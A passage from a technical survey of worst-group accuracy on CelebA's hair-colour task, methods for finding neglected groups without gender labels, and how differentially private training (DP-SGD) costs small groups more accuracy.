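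AUC depends only on how the classifier ranks images, not on the threshold for answering "blond". Suppose a model ranks every blond man above every non-blond man but gives every man a probability of being blond below one half. Its AUC for men is 1, but at the usual threshold of one half it misclassifies every blond man. If it also ranks women perfectly, the AUC gap is zero. AUC therefore helps show whether a model can distinguish blond men from other men, while worst-group accuracy describes the decisions it makes at the threshold.

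### Why score the worst group

The main argument for a worst-case standard is that it gives no credit for equalising groups by making the better-served ones worse off, which philosophers call "levelling down". In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) illustrate this with a cancer-screening system that misses more cancers among Black patients than among white ones. Once its developers have improved detection for Black patients as far as they can, they can close the remaining gap only by missing more cancers among white patients, which benefits no Black patient. Mittelstadt and colleagues add that the usual practice of reporting only a difference makes such losses impossible to detect, because it reduces at least two measurements to one. They still consider gaps useful as a warning that a system treats groups differently, and object mainly to using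 them to choose models.

Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, give a mathematical version of the argument. If a model has the same error rate $e$ on every group, its worst-group error is also $e$. A minimax model has the lowest possible worst-group error, so its error on every group is at most $e$. Equalising the errors can therefore never leave any group better off than the minimax model does, and may leave some worse off. This result applies only to a true minimax model. Diana and colleagues note that no efficient method is sure to find one for classification, so a neural network trained to minimise worst-group error is not guaranteed to do at least as well on every group as a model with equal errors.

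Worst-group accuracy is also useful because group proportions may change after training. Accuracy on any mixture of the four groups is a weighted average of their separate accuracies, so it cannot be lower than the worst of them. The training objective of Sagawa and colleagues relies on the corresponding fact that the average loss on any mixture cannot exceed the worst group's loss. If the four groups were equal in size, overall accuracy in the worked example would fall from 94.8% to 81%, but no mixture could bring it below 45%. This assumes that new photographs of blond men are about as difficult as those in the test set.

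There is also a moral argument for using worst-group accuracy. *Statistical Inference for Maximin Effects* (2020) traces minimax fairness to the philosopher John Rawls, whose max-min principle judges an arrangement by how well the worst-off fare. The principle matters most where errors harm people, as in medicine. Hair colour classification is a stand-in for such tasks, and its own errors do little harm.

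### Objections

Worst-group accuracy can rank a useless classifier above a useful one. Tossing a coin for every image would score about 50%, which is better than the 45% in the worked example and all of Sagawa and colleagues' standard models, even though the coin would be wrong about half of all images. Most papers on the CelebA groups also report average accuracy, which exposes cases like this.

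The score also reports the accuracy of only one group. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) observes that with more than two groups, many models can share the lowest possible worst-group error and still differ widely in their errors on the other groups. It proposes comparing such models on their second-worst group, then their third-worst, and so on. This breaks exact ties, but a tiny difference in the worst group would still outweigh large differences in the others.

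Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, report that their method reached 90.0% accuracy on CelebA's worst group and 92.2% on average, compared with 89.8% and 92.8% for a rival method called SSA. Their method leads by 0.2 points in worst-group accuracy, which is less than half of one test image if blond men are the worst group for both methods. SSA leads by 0.6 points in average accuracy, which is about 120 images.

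As a compromise, Diana and colleagues propose setting a maximum acceptable error for every group and minimising the overall error within that limit. They note that loosening the limit a little can sometimes reduce the overall error a lot. Mittelstadt and colleagues also favour minimum acceptable rates for each group. Both approaches require someone to decide what level is acceptable, which ranking by worst-group accuracy alone does not.

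Ghosal and Li follow the usual reading of high worst-group accuracy as a sign that a model relies less on the spurious attribute. This is reasonable, because a model that relied heavily on gender would misclassify many blond men. A low score is harder to interpret. A classifier that recognises 45% of blond women and 45% of blond men scores the same as one that recognises 85% and 45%, though only the second is less accurate for blond men than for blond women. Hardt and colleagues call a measure "oblivious" if it depends only on the correct labels, the predictions and the sensitive attribute. Worst-group accuracy is oblivious, so it cannot establish whether a model misses blond men because of their gender or because their hair is short or badly lit. Publishing all four group accuracies at least shows whether a model is weak on blond men in particular or on blond people in general.

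Finally, the score depends on the decision threshold. Lowering the threshold for "blond" raises accuracy on both blond groups and lowers it on both non-blond groups, without changing what the model has learned. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) reports a threshold effect on other data, with groups that combine demographic attributes but not the target. Adjusting thresholds to satisfy equalized odds lowered worst-group accuracy by 13.3 points, but worst-group balanced accuracy by only 3.2. Balanced accuracy averages a group's true-positive and true-negative rates. In the worked example, it is 90% for women and 72% for men, which correctly identifies men as the worse-served gender, while plain accuracy by gender does not. However, the 72% still hides how badly the classifier does on the 180 images of blond men.

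## When groups are finer than the label being predicted

A class is the set of all images with the same correct answer, so the hair-colour test has two classes, blond and not blond. The groups used for scoring can match the classes, cut across them or subdivide them. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) connects these choices with research on rare classes, minimax fairness and spurious correlations, respectively. The table shows all three choices for the worked example from the previous section.

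| Groups | Accuracies in the worked example | What they can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The classes: blond, not blond | 82.3%, 96.7% | Neglect of the rarer answer |
| Across the classes: women, men | 93.0%, 97.7% | More errors overall for one gender |
| Within the classes: the four groups | 95%, 99%, 85%, 45% | Failure on one gender within one class |

Accuracy on blond people (82.3%) is close to accuracy on blond women (85%) because women make up 93% of the blond test images. The 45% accuracy on blond men is visible only when accuracy is measured separately for each of the four hair-colour and gender groups. But sorting images into these groups requires a gender label, which the classifier does not predict and its developers may not have.

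### The argument, premise by premise

The case for subdividing the classes can be set out in five steps.

1. The training labels contain only hair colour.
2. Women appear in 94% of the blond training images.
3. A model can therefore lower its average loss by treating a female face as evidence of blond hair.
4. Balancing the two classes leaves women at 94% of the blond images.
5. Hair-colour labels alone therefore do not expose a failure on blond men.

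CelebA has gender labels, so the first premise is a restriction that researchers impose on training, though a realistic one. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) cites a chest X-ray model that was substantially worse at detecting a collapsed lung when the patient had no chest drain. Drains are the common treatment, so the patients without one were the clinically important group, but the labels did not separate them from the patients who had one.

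By the counts, women make up 94% of the blond images but only 52% of the non-blond images, so hair colour and gender are correlated. *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling* (2023) concludes that only the blond class has a spurious correlation with gender. Strictly, a correlation involves both classes, but only the blond class contains a very small group.

Using gender lowers the average loss, even though guessing from gender alone does not improve accuracy. If a model gave every training image a 14.9% probability of being blond, its average cross-entropy loss would be 0.421. Giving each woman 24.2% and each man 2.0% would reduce the loss by 14%, to 0.363. The benefit is smaller for a model that also uses the hair. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) notes that a large network can also fit the remaining blond men by memorising their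 photographs, which does not help it classify new photographs of blond men.

### Class balancing and group balancing

Class balancing gives the two hair colours equal weight in training. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to do this: discarding images from the larger class, drawing images from the smaller class more often, or multiplying the smaller class's loss. For CelebA, the multiplier would be 5.71, the class ratio reported in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024). All three methods treat blond women and blond men alike. Group balancing gives equal weight to all four combinations of hair colour and gender, so it requires gender labels.

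| Share of training weight | Original | Classes balanced | Groups balanced |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Non-blond women | 44.0% | 25.9% | 25% |
| Non-blond men | 41.1% | 24.1% | 25% |
| Blond women | 14.1% | 47.1% | 25% |
| Blond men | 0.9% | 2.9% | 25% |
| Women among blond people | 94.3% | 94.3% | 50% |

Class balancing still more than triples the weight given to blond men. In one set of experiments by Yang and colleagues, which used no gender labels in training or validation, class-balanced sampling raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 57.6% to 74.1%.

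Group balancing removes the correlation between gender and hair colour, because half of each gender's weight then falls on blond images. But developers who balance the groups by discarding images keep only 1,387 per group, or 3.4% of the training set in total.

Hill and colleagues studied an approach that requires less computation, in which only the last layer of a trained network is retrained, using held-out images. Earlier work had found that this raised worst-group accuracy even without group labels. In their experiments, retraining brought no improvement when the held-out images had the same group proportions as the training set, and a large one when the groups were better balanced. Class-balanced retraining therefore seems to work mainly because it also makes the groups more equal in size. The experiments did not support their initial hypothesis that training squeezes each class's images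 into nearly identical internal representations, dominated by the larger groups, and that held-out images avoid this problem.

### What hair-colour labels can reveal

Accuracy on the blond class can hide a failure on blond men unless it is very high. A classifier could recognise every blond woman in the test set and no blond men, and still be right on 93.2% of blond people. A classifier with 99% accuracy on this class misses at most 26 blond people, so even if all of them are men, it is right on at least 85% of blond men.

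The individual errors contain more information than the average. In the worked example, blond men are 0.9% of the test images but 9.6% of the errors. Anyone with the hair-colour labels can list the errors, but they would have to look at the photographs to tell which ones show men.

Sohoni and colleagues add a geometric argument that a large difference in accuracy between two subclasses implies they are at least partly separable inside the network. If the subclasses had the same distribution of internal features, the model would perform equally well on both, because its prediction depends only on those features. The fifth premise is too strong if it means that the labels and the model together contain no information about the failure, and several methods try to use that information.

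### Finding groups or hard images without gender labels

#### GEORGE

Sohoni and colleagues' method, GEORGE, infers groups by clustering. It first trains a model on the class labels with standard training and records each image's features from the layer before the output. It compresses these features and clusters them separately within each class, choosing the number of clusters by how well separated they are. It then trains a new model with group DRO, using the clusters as groups.

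On four image tasks, GEORGE reduced the error rate on the worst subclass by 22% on average, compared with 51% for group DRO with the true subclasses. Part of the remaining error may be unavoidable. Sohoni and colleagues distinguish subclasses that a model performs poorly on because they are rare from those that are inherently hard because they resemble the other class. Better grouping can help only with the first kind. A blond man whose hair looks brown in the photograph would be hard to classify even if the dataset were perfectly balanced.

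#### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, skip the clustering and give more weight to the first model's mistakes. Their method (JTT) has four steps:

1. Train a model on hair colour for a limited number of steps, $T$.
2. Collect the training images that it misclassifies.
3. Build a new training set with $\lambda$ copies of each misclassified image and one copy of every other image.
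4. Train the final model on this set.

JTT's performance depends on both settings. If $T$ is too small, the first model gets too many images wrong for its errors to be informative, and if $T$ is too large, it memorises the training set and leaves no errors to collect. With well-chosen settings, JTT reached 81.1% accuracy on CelebA's worst group, compared with 47.2% for standard training. Average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 88.0%, only slightly above the 85% to 87% that a classifier would get by always predicting "not blond".

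#### Learning to Split

A model's training errors also depend on its size and how long it trains. Bao and Barzilay (2022), in *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection*, instead look for a way to split the data so that a model trained on one part fails to generalise to the other. One network, the Splitter, divides the images into two parts, initially at random. A second network, the Predictor, learns to predict hair colour from one part and is tested on the other. The Splitter then learns to move correctly classified images out of the test part and leave the misclassified ones there. Penalties keep about three quarters of the images in the training part and the proportion of blond people similar in both. The cycle repeats with a new Predictor each time until the accuracy gap between the two parts stops growing.

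Combining hair colour with the side of the split gives four substitute groups for group DRO. The resulting model scored 83.3% on CelebA's true worst group and 87.2% on average.

#### Automatic feature reweighting

Qiu and colleagues' automatic feature reweighting (AFR) changes only the last layer. Standard training uses 80% of the training images. The method then computes the probability $\hat p_i$ that this model gives to the correct answer for each of the other images, and retrains the last layer with weights

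$$\mu_i\propto \beta_{y_i}\,e^{-\gamma \hat p_i},$$

where $\beta_{y_i}$ balances the classes and $\gamma$ sets the emphasis on hard images. At $\gamma=4$, an image with $\hat p_i=0.1$ gets about 25 times the weight of one from the same class with $\hat p_i=0.9$. A further penalty keeps the new layer close to the old one. AFR scored 82.0% on CelebA's worst group and 91.3% on average.

Qiu and colleagues also investigated why the method did not do better. Blond women have the second-lowest accuracy and greatly outnumber blond men, so they receive much of the extra weight. Raising $\gamma$ enough to help blond men lowered accuracy on the non-blond groups. Retraining the same layer with weights that balanced the groups exactly reached 86%. They then trained a neural network to compute the best possible weights from the first model's predictions and the hair-colour labels, but it could not balance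 the groups either. This is strong evidence that reweighting based only on that information has a limit on CelebA.

Correct-N-Contrast (CNC) avoids this limit by changing the features as well. It trains a second model to give similar features to images of the same class that the first model classified differently, and different features to images of different classes that the first model classified alike. Qiu and colleagues list its worst-group accuracy as 88.8%.

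#### Neural classification trees

The method in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) keeps the groups it infers in the finished classifier. It assigns each correctly classified training image to an "easy" branch and each misclassified one to a "hard" branch, then trains new outputs to predict both the class and the branch. Repeating this builds a tree. To decide when to stop, the method groups the validation images by predicted class and first branch, and checks that the lowest accuracy among these substitute groups has not fallen by more than a statistical tolerance.

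The hard branches received 73% of the blond men, so the method finds most of the group, but the branches may also contain many other people. If they also held 10% of the blond women, blond women would outnumber blond men there by more than two to one in a sample with the training set's proportions.

Garg and colleagues' theory assumes that the first model predicts the label almost entirely from the spurious attribute. That is plausible for Waterbirds, where the background nearly determines the label. A CelebA model that relied on gender this way would classify nearly every woman as blond, although three quarters of the women are not.

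#### Mislabelled images and remaining gender features

Methods that give more weight to images the model misclassifies can also give more weight to mislabelled images. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that CelebA's attribute labels are inconsistent and sometimes wrong. If annotators had marked 1% of the non-blond men as blond, those mislabelled images would make up nearly half of the images labelled as blond men. Bao and Barzilay acknowledge that their Splitter could separate correct labels from wrong ones instead of finding a neglected group, and that training to improve accuracy on the worse side of the split would then make the model memorise the wrong labels.

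A higher score also does not mean that the network has stopped detecting gender. *BiasFlow* (2026) makes this point about training with group labels, and it applies even more clearly to AFR, which changes only the last layer.

### Choosing the final model

Most of these methods still use gender labels after training to choose settings such as $T$, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ and the stopping point. For JTT, CNC and AFR, the researchers chose the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation images with known gender. GEORGE and Learning to Split instead use worst-case accuracy on the groups they infer. The table gives CelebA results listed by Qiu and colleagues and by Bao and Barzilay.

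| Method | Gender labels in training | Gender labels for choosing the model | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Standard training | No | No | 41.1% | 95.8% |
| Standard training | No | Yes | 47.2% | 95.6% |
| JTT | No | No | 40.6% | Not listed |
| JTT | No | Yes | 81.1% | 88.0% |
| AFR | No | Yes | 82.0% | 91.3% |
| Learning to Split with group DRO | No | No | 83.3% | 87.2% |
| CNC | No | Yes | 88.8% | 89.9% |
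| Group DRO with predicted gender | Predicted | Yes | 88.9% | 91.4% |
| Group DRO | Yes | Yes | 88.9% | 92.9% |

Without gender labels for model selection, JTT did no better than standard training. Its advantage therefore depended on gender labels for the 19,867 validation images, only 182 of which show blond men.

Bao and Barzilay also used those labels to train a gender classifier on the validation images, applied it to the training images and gave the predicted genders to group DRO. The classifier was 97.7% accurate, and worst-group accuracy matched that of group DRO with the true labels. Using validation labels only to choose settings therefore wastes much of their value.

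The practice remains common. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses worst-group accuracy to select the final version of every method it compares, including methods that need no group labels in training. This makes the comparison consistent, but the scores then depend on group labels that a developer may not have.

#### Selecting by worst-class accuracy

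Yang and colleagues found that developers can often choose a good version of a model without gender labels. They trained more than 10,000 models, covering 20 methods and 12 datasets, and compared rules for deciding when to stop training. On average, the best rule was to pick the version with the highest accuracy on its worst class, which needs only the target labels. Across six datasets, this rule gave worst-group accuracy an average of 1.8 points below the best possible choice, compared with 15.0 points below when selecting by overall accuracy.

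On CelebA, the worst-class rule lost 5.0 points, its largest loss on any of the six datasets, and selecting by overall accuracy lost 18.6. Selecting by the average of the two classes' accuracies lost 4.4 points, slightly less than the worst-class rule, but the losses varied so much between models that this difference means little.

The rule probably works on CelebA because the worst group, blond men, belongs to the class on which standard training does poorly. A model that predicts "blond" more often is more accurate on both blond women and blond men. The rule picks that model mainly because of its higher accuracy on the women, who make up 94% of the blond validation images.

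The rule can fail when accuracy on the two groups moves in opposite directions. Suppose one model correctly classifies 90% of blond women and 40% of blond men, while another correctly classifies 85% and 70%. With the test set's proportions, their accuracies on the blond class are 86.6% and 84.0%. If both models are more accurate on non-blond people than on blond people, the rule chooses the first model, which is 30 percentage points worse on blond men. The rule would also be less informative on Yazdan Parast and colleagues' CelebA\*, where both classes contain a small group.

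Some training methods perform poorly even with a good selection rule. With worst-class selection, Yang and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 48.3% for JTT on CelebA, below the 57.6% for standard training. Class balancing scored highest of their methods, at 74.1%. Bao and Barzilay measured 83.3% for Learning to Split, though the two studies used different training runs and hyperparameter searches.

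### How combinations run out of images

The four groups subdivide each class once. Adding a further attribute, such as eyeglasses or age, would show whether a model fails on a particular kind of blond man, but each yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of cells. If $k$ added attributes each split the 180 blond men in the test set evenly and independently, the number per cell is

$$\frac{180}{2^k}.$$

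Adding one attribute leaves an average of 90 images per cell, adding two leaves 45, and adding three leaves about 22. In a cell of 22 images, a single error changes accuracy by more than four points. With eight added attributes, the average cell contains less than one image.

Real attributes usually split a group less evenly, so some cells empty sooner. If only 5% of the blond men have an attribute, splitting on it once leaves nine men in the smaller cell. The 40 attributes define about a trillion combinations, but the dataset has only roughly 200,000 images. Even the 2,048 subpopulations used in one later experiment would average fewer than ten images each in the official test set.

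Checking attributes one at a time does not solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues give an example from imSitu, a dataset of photographed activities. The labels "unloading" and "indoors" each appear more often with men, but images with both labels more often show women, typically unloading laundry or dishes. In an artificial dataset, they balanced each individual attribute between two groups but left 80% of the images with a certain pair of attributes in one group. Models trained on this data raised that share to 99% in their predictions, and measures based on single attributes did not detect the increase.

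Zhao and colleagues conclude that balancing every combination is likely to be infeasible. Inferring the groups leads to the same shortage of images. Sohoni and colleagues found that using too many clusters made estimates of worst-case accuracy pessimistic and unstable.

### Who chooses the attributes

Measuring worst-group accuracy requires deciding which subdivisions count as groups. If any set of images could count, an imperfect classifier's worst group would be the images it gets wrong, and its accuracy on them would be zero. Sohoni and colleagues therefore assume that subclasses have some meaningful structure in the data.

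Another approach, conditional value at risk (CVaR), fixes the group's size but not its membership. It averages the loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of images with the highest losses. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.85% would cover as many training images as there are blond men, but those images could be badly lit photographs of women. In Bao and Barzilay's comparison, training to minimise CVaR gave 64.4% accuracy on CelebA's worst group when gender labels were used to select the model, and 36.1% when they were not.

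The available labels limit the choice of groups. Zhao and colleagues point out that their measure can detect problems only for attributes that have been annotated. They also object to the gender labels, which record other people's judgements and reduce gender to two categories. A worst-group score on CelebA therefore describes people whom annotators perceived as men, whether or not they identify as men.

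Automatic methods can find groups that nobody thought to label, but people still have to decide what a discovered group means. Bao and Barzilay call bias a "human-defined" notion and describe their splits as a tool for finding possible problems that does not guarantee fairness. Their method also needs examples that break the correlation. If CelebA had no blond men, splitting its images could not show how a classifier would perform on them.

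### Keeping gender labels private

Gender labels help find and fix the failure, but people may not want to disclose them. Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* that predicting labels that people meant to withhold can itself violate their privacy, and that a wrong prediction can misrepresent them. This objection applies to the gender classifier that performed well for Bao and Barzilay.

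Lokhande and colleagues instead keep the disclosed labels and consider many possible assignments for everyone else, requiring each group's overall share to stay close to a known or estimated value. At each step, the method finds the allowed assignment with the largest worst-group loss and trains the model to reduce that loss. If the true assignment is among those allowed, this loss is an upper bound on the true worst-group loss, so reducing it lowers that bound. The estimated shares are reliable only if people who withhold their gender resemble those who disclose it, and they may well not. Loosening the constraint can allow for this, but training then has to guard against less realistic assignments.

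*Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints* (Kamalaruban, Burrell and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between two organisations. A developer has images with target labels, and an auditor has different images with gender labels. Both start from the same pre-trained network, keep its parameters fixed, and train an adapter, which is a small set of additional parameters. They may exchange adapters but not images, labels or the final layers that make the predictions. In the most successful version, the auditor trains an adapter to recognise gender, and the developer trains another to predict the target, with a penalty intended to keep the two adapters from overlapping.

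They tested this on three CelebA targets: baldness, smiling and wearing a hat. For baldness, the difference in true-positive rate between men and women fell from 43 points to 2, and overall accuracy rose slightly. For smiling, the difference stayed at 4 points.

The baldness result is less reliable than it looks. The reported rates imply that both models labelled fewer than ten of the roughly 17,700 women in the test set as bald, so the women's true-positive rate depends on a handful of images. Kamalaruban and colleagues also split the images at random, which can put photographs of the same celebrity in both the training and test sets. The study did not test blond hair or report worst-group accuracy.

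The exchange protects the auditor's stored labels from direct disclosure, but it does not make gender secret, because the developer has the photographs and could train a gender classifier on a modest number of labelled faces. The adapter may also retain information about the auditor's training images. Kamalaruban and colleagues leave differentially private sharing of adapters to future work, and warn that such sharing could make bias harder to reduce.

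DP-SGD's privacy guarantee can cover a gender label if the label is part of the training record and the privacy analysis includes any reweighting that uses it. The guarantee does not automatically cover gender labels used to choose the final model. A developer who chooses the model that is most accurate on the 182 blond men in the validation set has used those men's data outside the private training, and needs a separate private selection step to protect it.

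## How private training can cost small groups more

DP-SGD applies the same clipping limit and noise to every image, but small groups can lose more accuracy than large ones. Clipping shortens large gradients, which often come from groups that the model has not yet learned. Noise can hide a signal that only a few images carry.

### Clipping

A batch of 4,096 CelebA training images contains about 35 blond men on average. Suppose that the model does badly on them, so that each of their gradients has length 10, while every other image's gradient has length 1. Before clipping, blond men supply

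$$\frac{35\times 10}{35\times 10+4{,}061\times 1}\approx 8\%$$

of the summed gradient lengths. Clipping at $C=1$ shortens each of their gradients to a tenth and leaves the others alone. Their share falls to 35/4,096, or 0.85%, which is simply their share of the images.

In standard training, misclassified images have longer gradients and so move the parameters more, which partly corrects poor accuracy on small groups. Clipping limits this correction by capping the length of each gradient. However, the calculation ignores the directions of the gradients, and gradients that point in different directions partly cancel when DP-SGD adds them.

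### Noise

The noise has a random direction and favours no group, but it is larger relative to the contribution of a small group.

Suppose that a group has $n_k$ training images, and that their clipped gradients all have length $C$ and point the same way throughout training. Each step includes about $n_kB/N$ of them, so after $T$ steps their combined push has length $Tn_kCB/N$. The noise along that direction partly cancels from step to step and has a typical size of $\sqrt{T}\sigma C$. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

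$$\frac{T\,n_k\,C\,B/N}{\sqrt{T}\,\sigma C}=n_k\,\frac{B\sqrt T}{\sigma N}\;\propto\; n_k\,\varepsilon,$$

where the last step uses the earlier rule of thumb for epsilon. By this estimate, halving epsilon hides a group about as much as deleting half its images. The ratio for blond men, with 1,387 training images, is about one fifty-second of the ratio for non-blond women. Real gradients shrink and turn as the model learns, so the formula is only a rough guide.

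### Experiments on faces and digits

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested gender classification with 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones in the training set. Private training reduced accuracy more on the darker-skinned faces. The 5,000 test images had the same proportions, so only about 83 showed darker-skinned people, and each error changed that group's accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. The lighter-skinned faces came from Diversity in Faces and the darker-skinned ones from UTKFace, so a difference in photographic style could account for some of the effect.

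This experiment did not use CelebA. In a table of earlier work, Berrada and colleagues list it under Diversity in Faces, with an accuracy gap of about 12%. They also list a gap of about 20% for a 2020 study in which Farrand and colleagues trained smile detectors on CelebA, using a 70/30 mix of men and women. In that study, a stricter epsilon gave a smaller gap for one combination of gender mix and clipping limit.

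Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained age classifiers on 60,000 images from Diversity in Faces and measured their accuracy on 72 combinations of age, gender and skin colour. The private model tended to be less accurate on the smaller combinations. Accuracy fell most on the combinations where the standard model was already weak, a pattern they call "the poor get poorer".

Their experiment on handwritten digits, with the 8s as the small group, also separated the effects of clipping and noise. The table gives accuracy on the 8s.

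| | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---:|---:|
| Without clipping | 97% | 93% |
| With clipping | 93% | 77% |

Clipping or noise alone lowers accuracy on the 8s by 4 points, but using both lowers it by 20. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that without clipping, the gradients of the 8s were long enough to outweigh the noise. With clipping alone, the shortened gradients could still adjust parts of the model that other digits did not affect. With both, the only differentially private version, the average gradient for the 8s before clipping reached a length of 170 and was still 110 after 60 passes over the data. The model was still far from fitting the 8s, but after clipping their gradients were too short to stand out from the noise.

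Larger batches narrowed the gap between the digits but also increased epsilon. With only 50 images of the digit 8, the private model could not learn it at any epsilon below 10. Both results fit the estimate that the signal depends on the number of images multiplied by epsilon.

### When the larger group loses more

Small groups do not always lose the most. In *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, Xu, Du and Wu also report the following results on two census datasets.

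| Dataset | Men | Women | Accuracy lost by men | Accuracy lost by women |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Adult | 30,527 | 14,695 | 7.4 points | 2.8 points |
| Dutch | 30,273 | 30,147 | 15.3 points | 4.7 points |
| Dutch, with fewer women | 30,000 | 10,000 | 8.6 points | 24.0 points |

In the Adult dataset, men were the larger group and lost more accuracy under private training. Men also lost more in the original Dutch dataset, although the groups were equal in size and the standard model was more accurate for men. In both datasets, men had larger gradients during private training. Removing two thirds of the Dutch women made women lose more, which shows that group size still matters.

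Xu and colleagues explain this with a bound on how far clipping and noise can shift a group's average gradient. If the batch contains $b_k$ images from group $k$, the expected error is at most

$$\frac{C}{\varepsilon\, b_k}+\frac{1}{b_k}\sum_{i\in k}\max(0,\lVert g_i\rVert-C).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the privacy parameter for a single step, and the noise follows a Laplace distribution, which simplifies the analysis. The first term is the effect of noise, which is about 52 times as large for blond men as for non-blond women. The second term is the average length that clipping removes, which in the worked example is 9 for blond men and zero for everyone else.

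Group size affects the second term only indirectly. A model usually learns a small group more slowly, so that group's gradients stay long, but a large group with complicated data can have long gradients too. A small group can also be easy to learn. In a test on nature photographs, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that both the private and the standard model classified reptiles well, even though reptiles were relatively rare.

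### How much the settings matter

Xu and colleagues also repeated the digit experiment, and accuracy on the 8s fell by 68 points instead of 20. Both teams used 500 images of the 8, the same noise multiplier, batches of 256 and 60 passes over the data, but their learning rates differed.

| Experiment | Learning rate | Clipping limit | Standard accuracy on 8s | Private accuracy on 8s |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
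| Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov | 0.05 | 1 | 97% | 77% |
| Xu and colleagues | 0.01 | 1 | 93% | 25% |
| Xu and colleagues | 0.01 | 5 | 93% | 82% |

When most gradients are longer than the limit, raising the limit fivefold lengthens both the clipped gradients and the noise, so it has about the same effect as raising the learning rate fivefold. Epsilon stays the same. Xu and colleagues' model recovered most of its lost accuracy on the 8s this way, so the 68-point loss came largely from the model learning too slowly.

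A disparity remained after this change. At the limit of 5, the 8s lost 11.0 points and the 2s lost only 1.5. Whether such gaps persist between private and standard models of equal accuracy is a separate question.

### Separate clipping limits for each group

Xu and colleagues' remedy, DPSGD-F, gives each group its own clipping limit. Each step has four parts:

1. Count how many of each group's gradients in the batch are longer than a base limit $C_0$, and add noise to the counts.
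2. Set the group's limit to $C_k=C_0(1+f_k/f)$, where $f_k$ is the fraction of its gradients above $C_0$ and $f$ is the fraction for the whole batch.
3. Clip each gradient at its own group's limit.
4. Add noise in proportion to the largest of these limits.

If 90% of blond men's gradients were longer than $C_0$, compared with 30% of all gradients in the batch, the clipping limit for blond men would be $4C_0$. The counts use little of the privacy budget, because one image can change a count by at most one.

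On the digits, DPSGD-F reduced the loss to 4.3 points for the 8s and 2.8 for the 2s. Its highest group clipping limit was close to 3, but a common limit of 3 gave losses of 20.1 and 2.3 points, so the improvement did not come just from clipping less. In the census experiments, the losses for men and women differed by less than two points. Weighting groups by size alone equalised the losses on the digits, at 15 points each, but made no difference on Adult, where the smaller group did not have the larger loss.

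DPSGD-F requires a group label for every training image. Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, object that collecting these labels creates privacy risks and that some organisations may not be allowed to use them. The method also protects groups unequally. The noise matches the largest clipping limit, so a group with a lower limit gets stronger protection than the reported epsilon indicates, while the group with the longest gradients gets only the reported level.

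There is also some doubt about how much noise the method adds in practice. In the pseudocode that Esipova and colleagues based on Xu and colleagues' program, the noise is proportional to $C_0$, but their text says that the largest limit determines it. At least one group's $f_k$ must be at least $f$, so ignoring the noise in the counts, the largest limit is at least $2C_0$. If the program follows the pseudocode, it adds at most half the noise that the guarantee requires, and the true epsilon is higher than the reported one.

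### Distance from the decision boundary

The gradient lengths do not fully explain which images suffer from noise. Tran, Dinh and Fioretto (2021), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens*, measure harm by a group's excess loss, which is its average loss under private training minus its average loss under standard training. They split the excess loss from one DP-SGD step into a clipping term and a noise term. For group $a$, the noise term is approximately

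$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_a)\,C^2\sigma^2 .$$

$H_a$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the group's loss. Its trace, $\mathrm{Tr}(H_a)$, adds up the curvature over all the parameters. Noise is as likely to move the parameters downhill as uphill, so the effect of the slope averages out, but the effect of curvature remains because a push in either direction from the bottom of a narrow valley raises the loss.

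A linear classifier shows which images have high curvature. If it gives the correct answer a probability $\hat p$, the image's gradient has length $(1-\hat p)\lVert x\rVert$ and its curvature is $\hat p(1-\hat p)\lVert x\rVert^2$. For an input of length 1:

| Probability of the correct answer | Gradient length | Curvature |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

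Noise does the most harm to images near the decision boundary, where a small change in the parameters can switch the prediction. Clipping mainly affects confident mistakes. Blond men could suffer from both if some of their images lie near the boundary and others are confidently misclassified. Inputs with larger norms increase both effects, and Tran and colleagues found that groups with larger input norms tended to have more excess loss on tabular data.

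They also prove that clipping harms group $a$ more than group $b$ whenever

$$\lVert g_a\rVert\left(p_a-\tfrac{p_a^2}{2}\right)\;\ge\;\tfrac52C+\lVert g_b\rVert\left(1+p_b+\tfrac{p_b^2}{2}\right),$$

where $g_a$ and $g_b$ are the groups' average gradients and $p_a$ and $p_b$ are their shares of the training data. The proof assumes a convex loss, which neural networks do not have.

The condition is of little use for a group as small as blond men. If $C=1$ and everyone else's average gradient has length 1, blond men's average gradient would need a length of nearly 590 to meet it. Clipping can do unequal harm even when the condition isn't met. Esipova and colleagues found that, on the Adult dataset, the corresponding bound missed this unequal harm at every step they measured.

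To reduce the harm, Tran and colleagues add two penalties to the training loss, one for differences between groups in the effect of clipping and one for differences in closeness to the boundary. With well-chosen weights, the penalties reduced both groups' excess loss on a bank marketing dataset and narrowed the gap between them, but also slowed training. When Esipova and colleagues tried the method on Adult, it narrowed the gap in excess loss but slightly widened the gap in accuracy loss. They could not run the available code on their CelebA networks.

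### Changes in gradient direction

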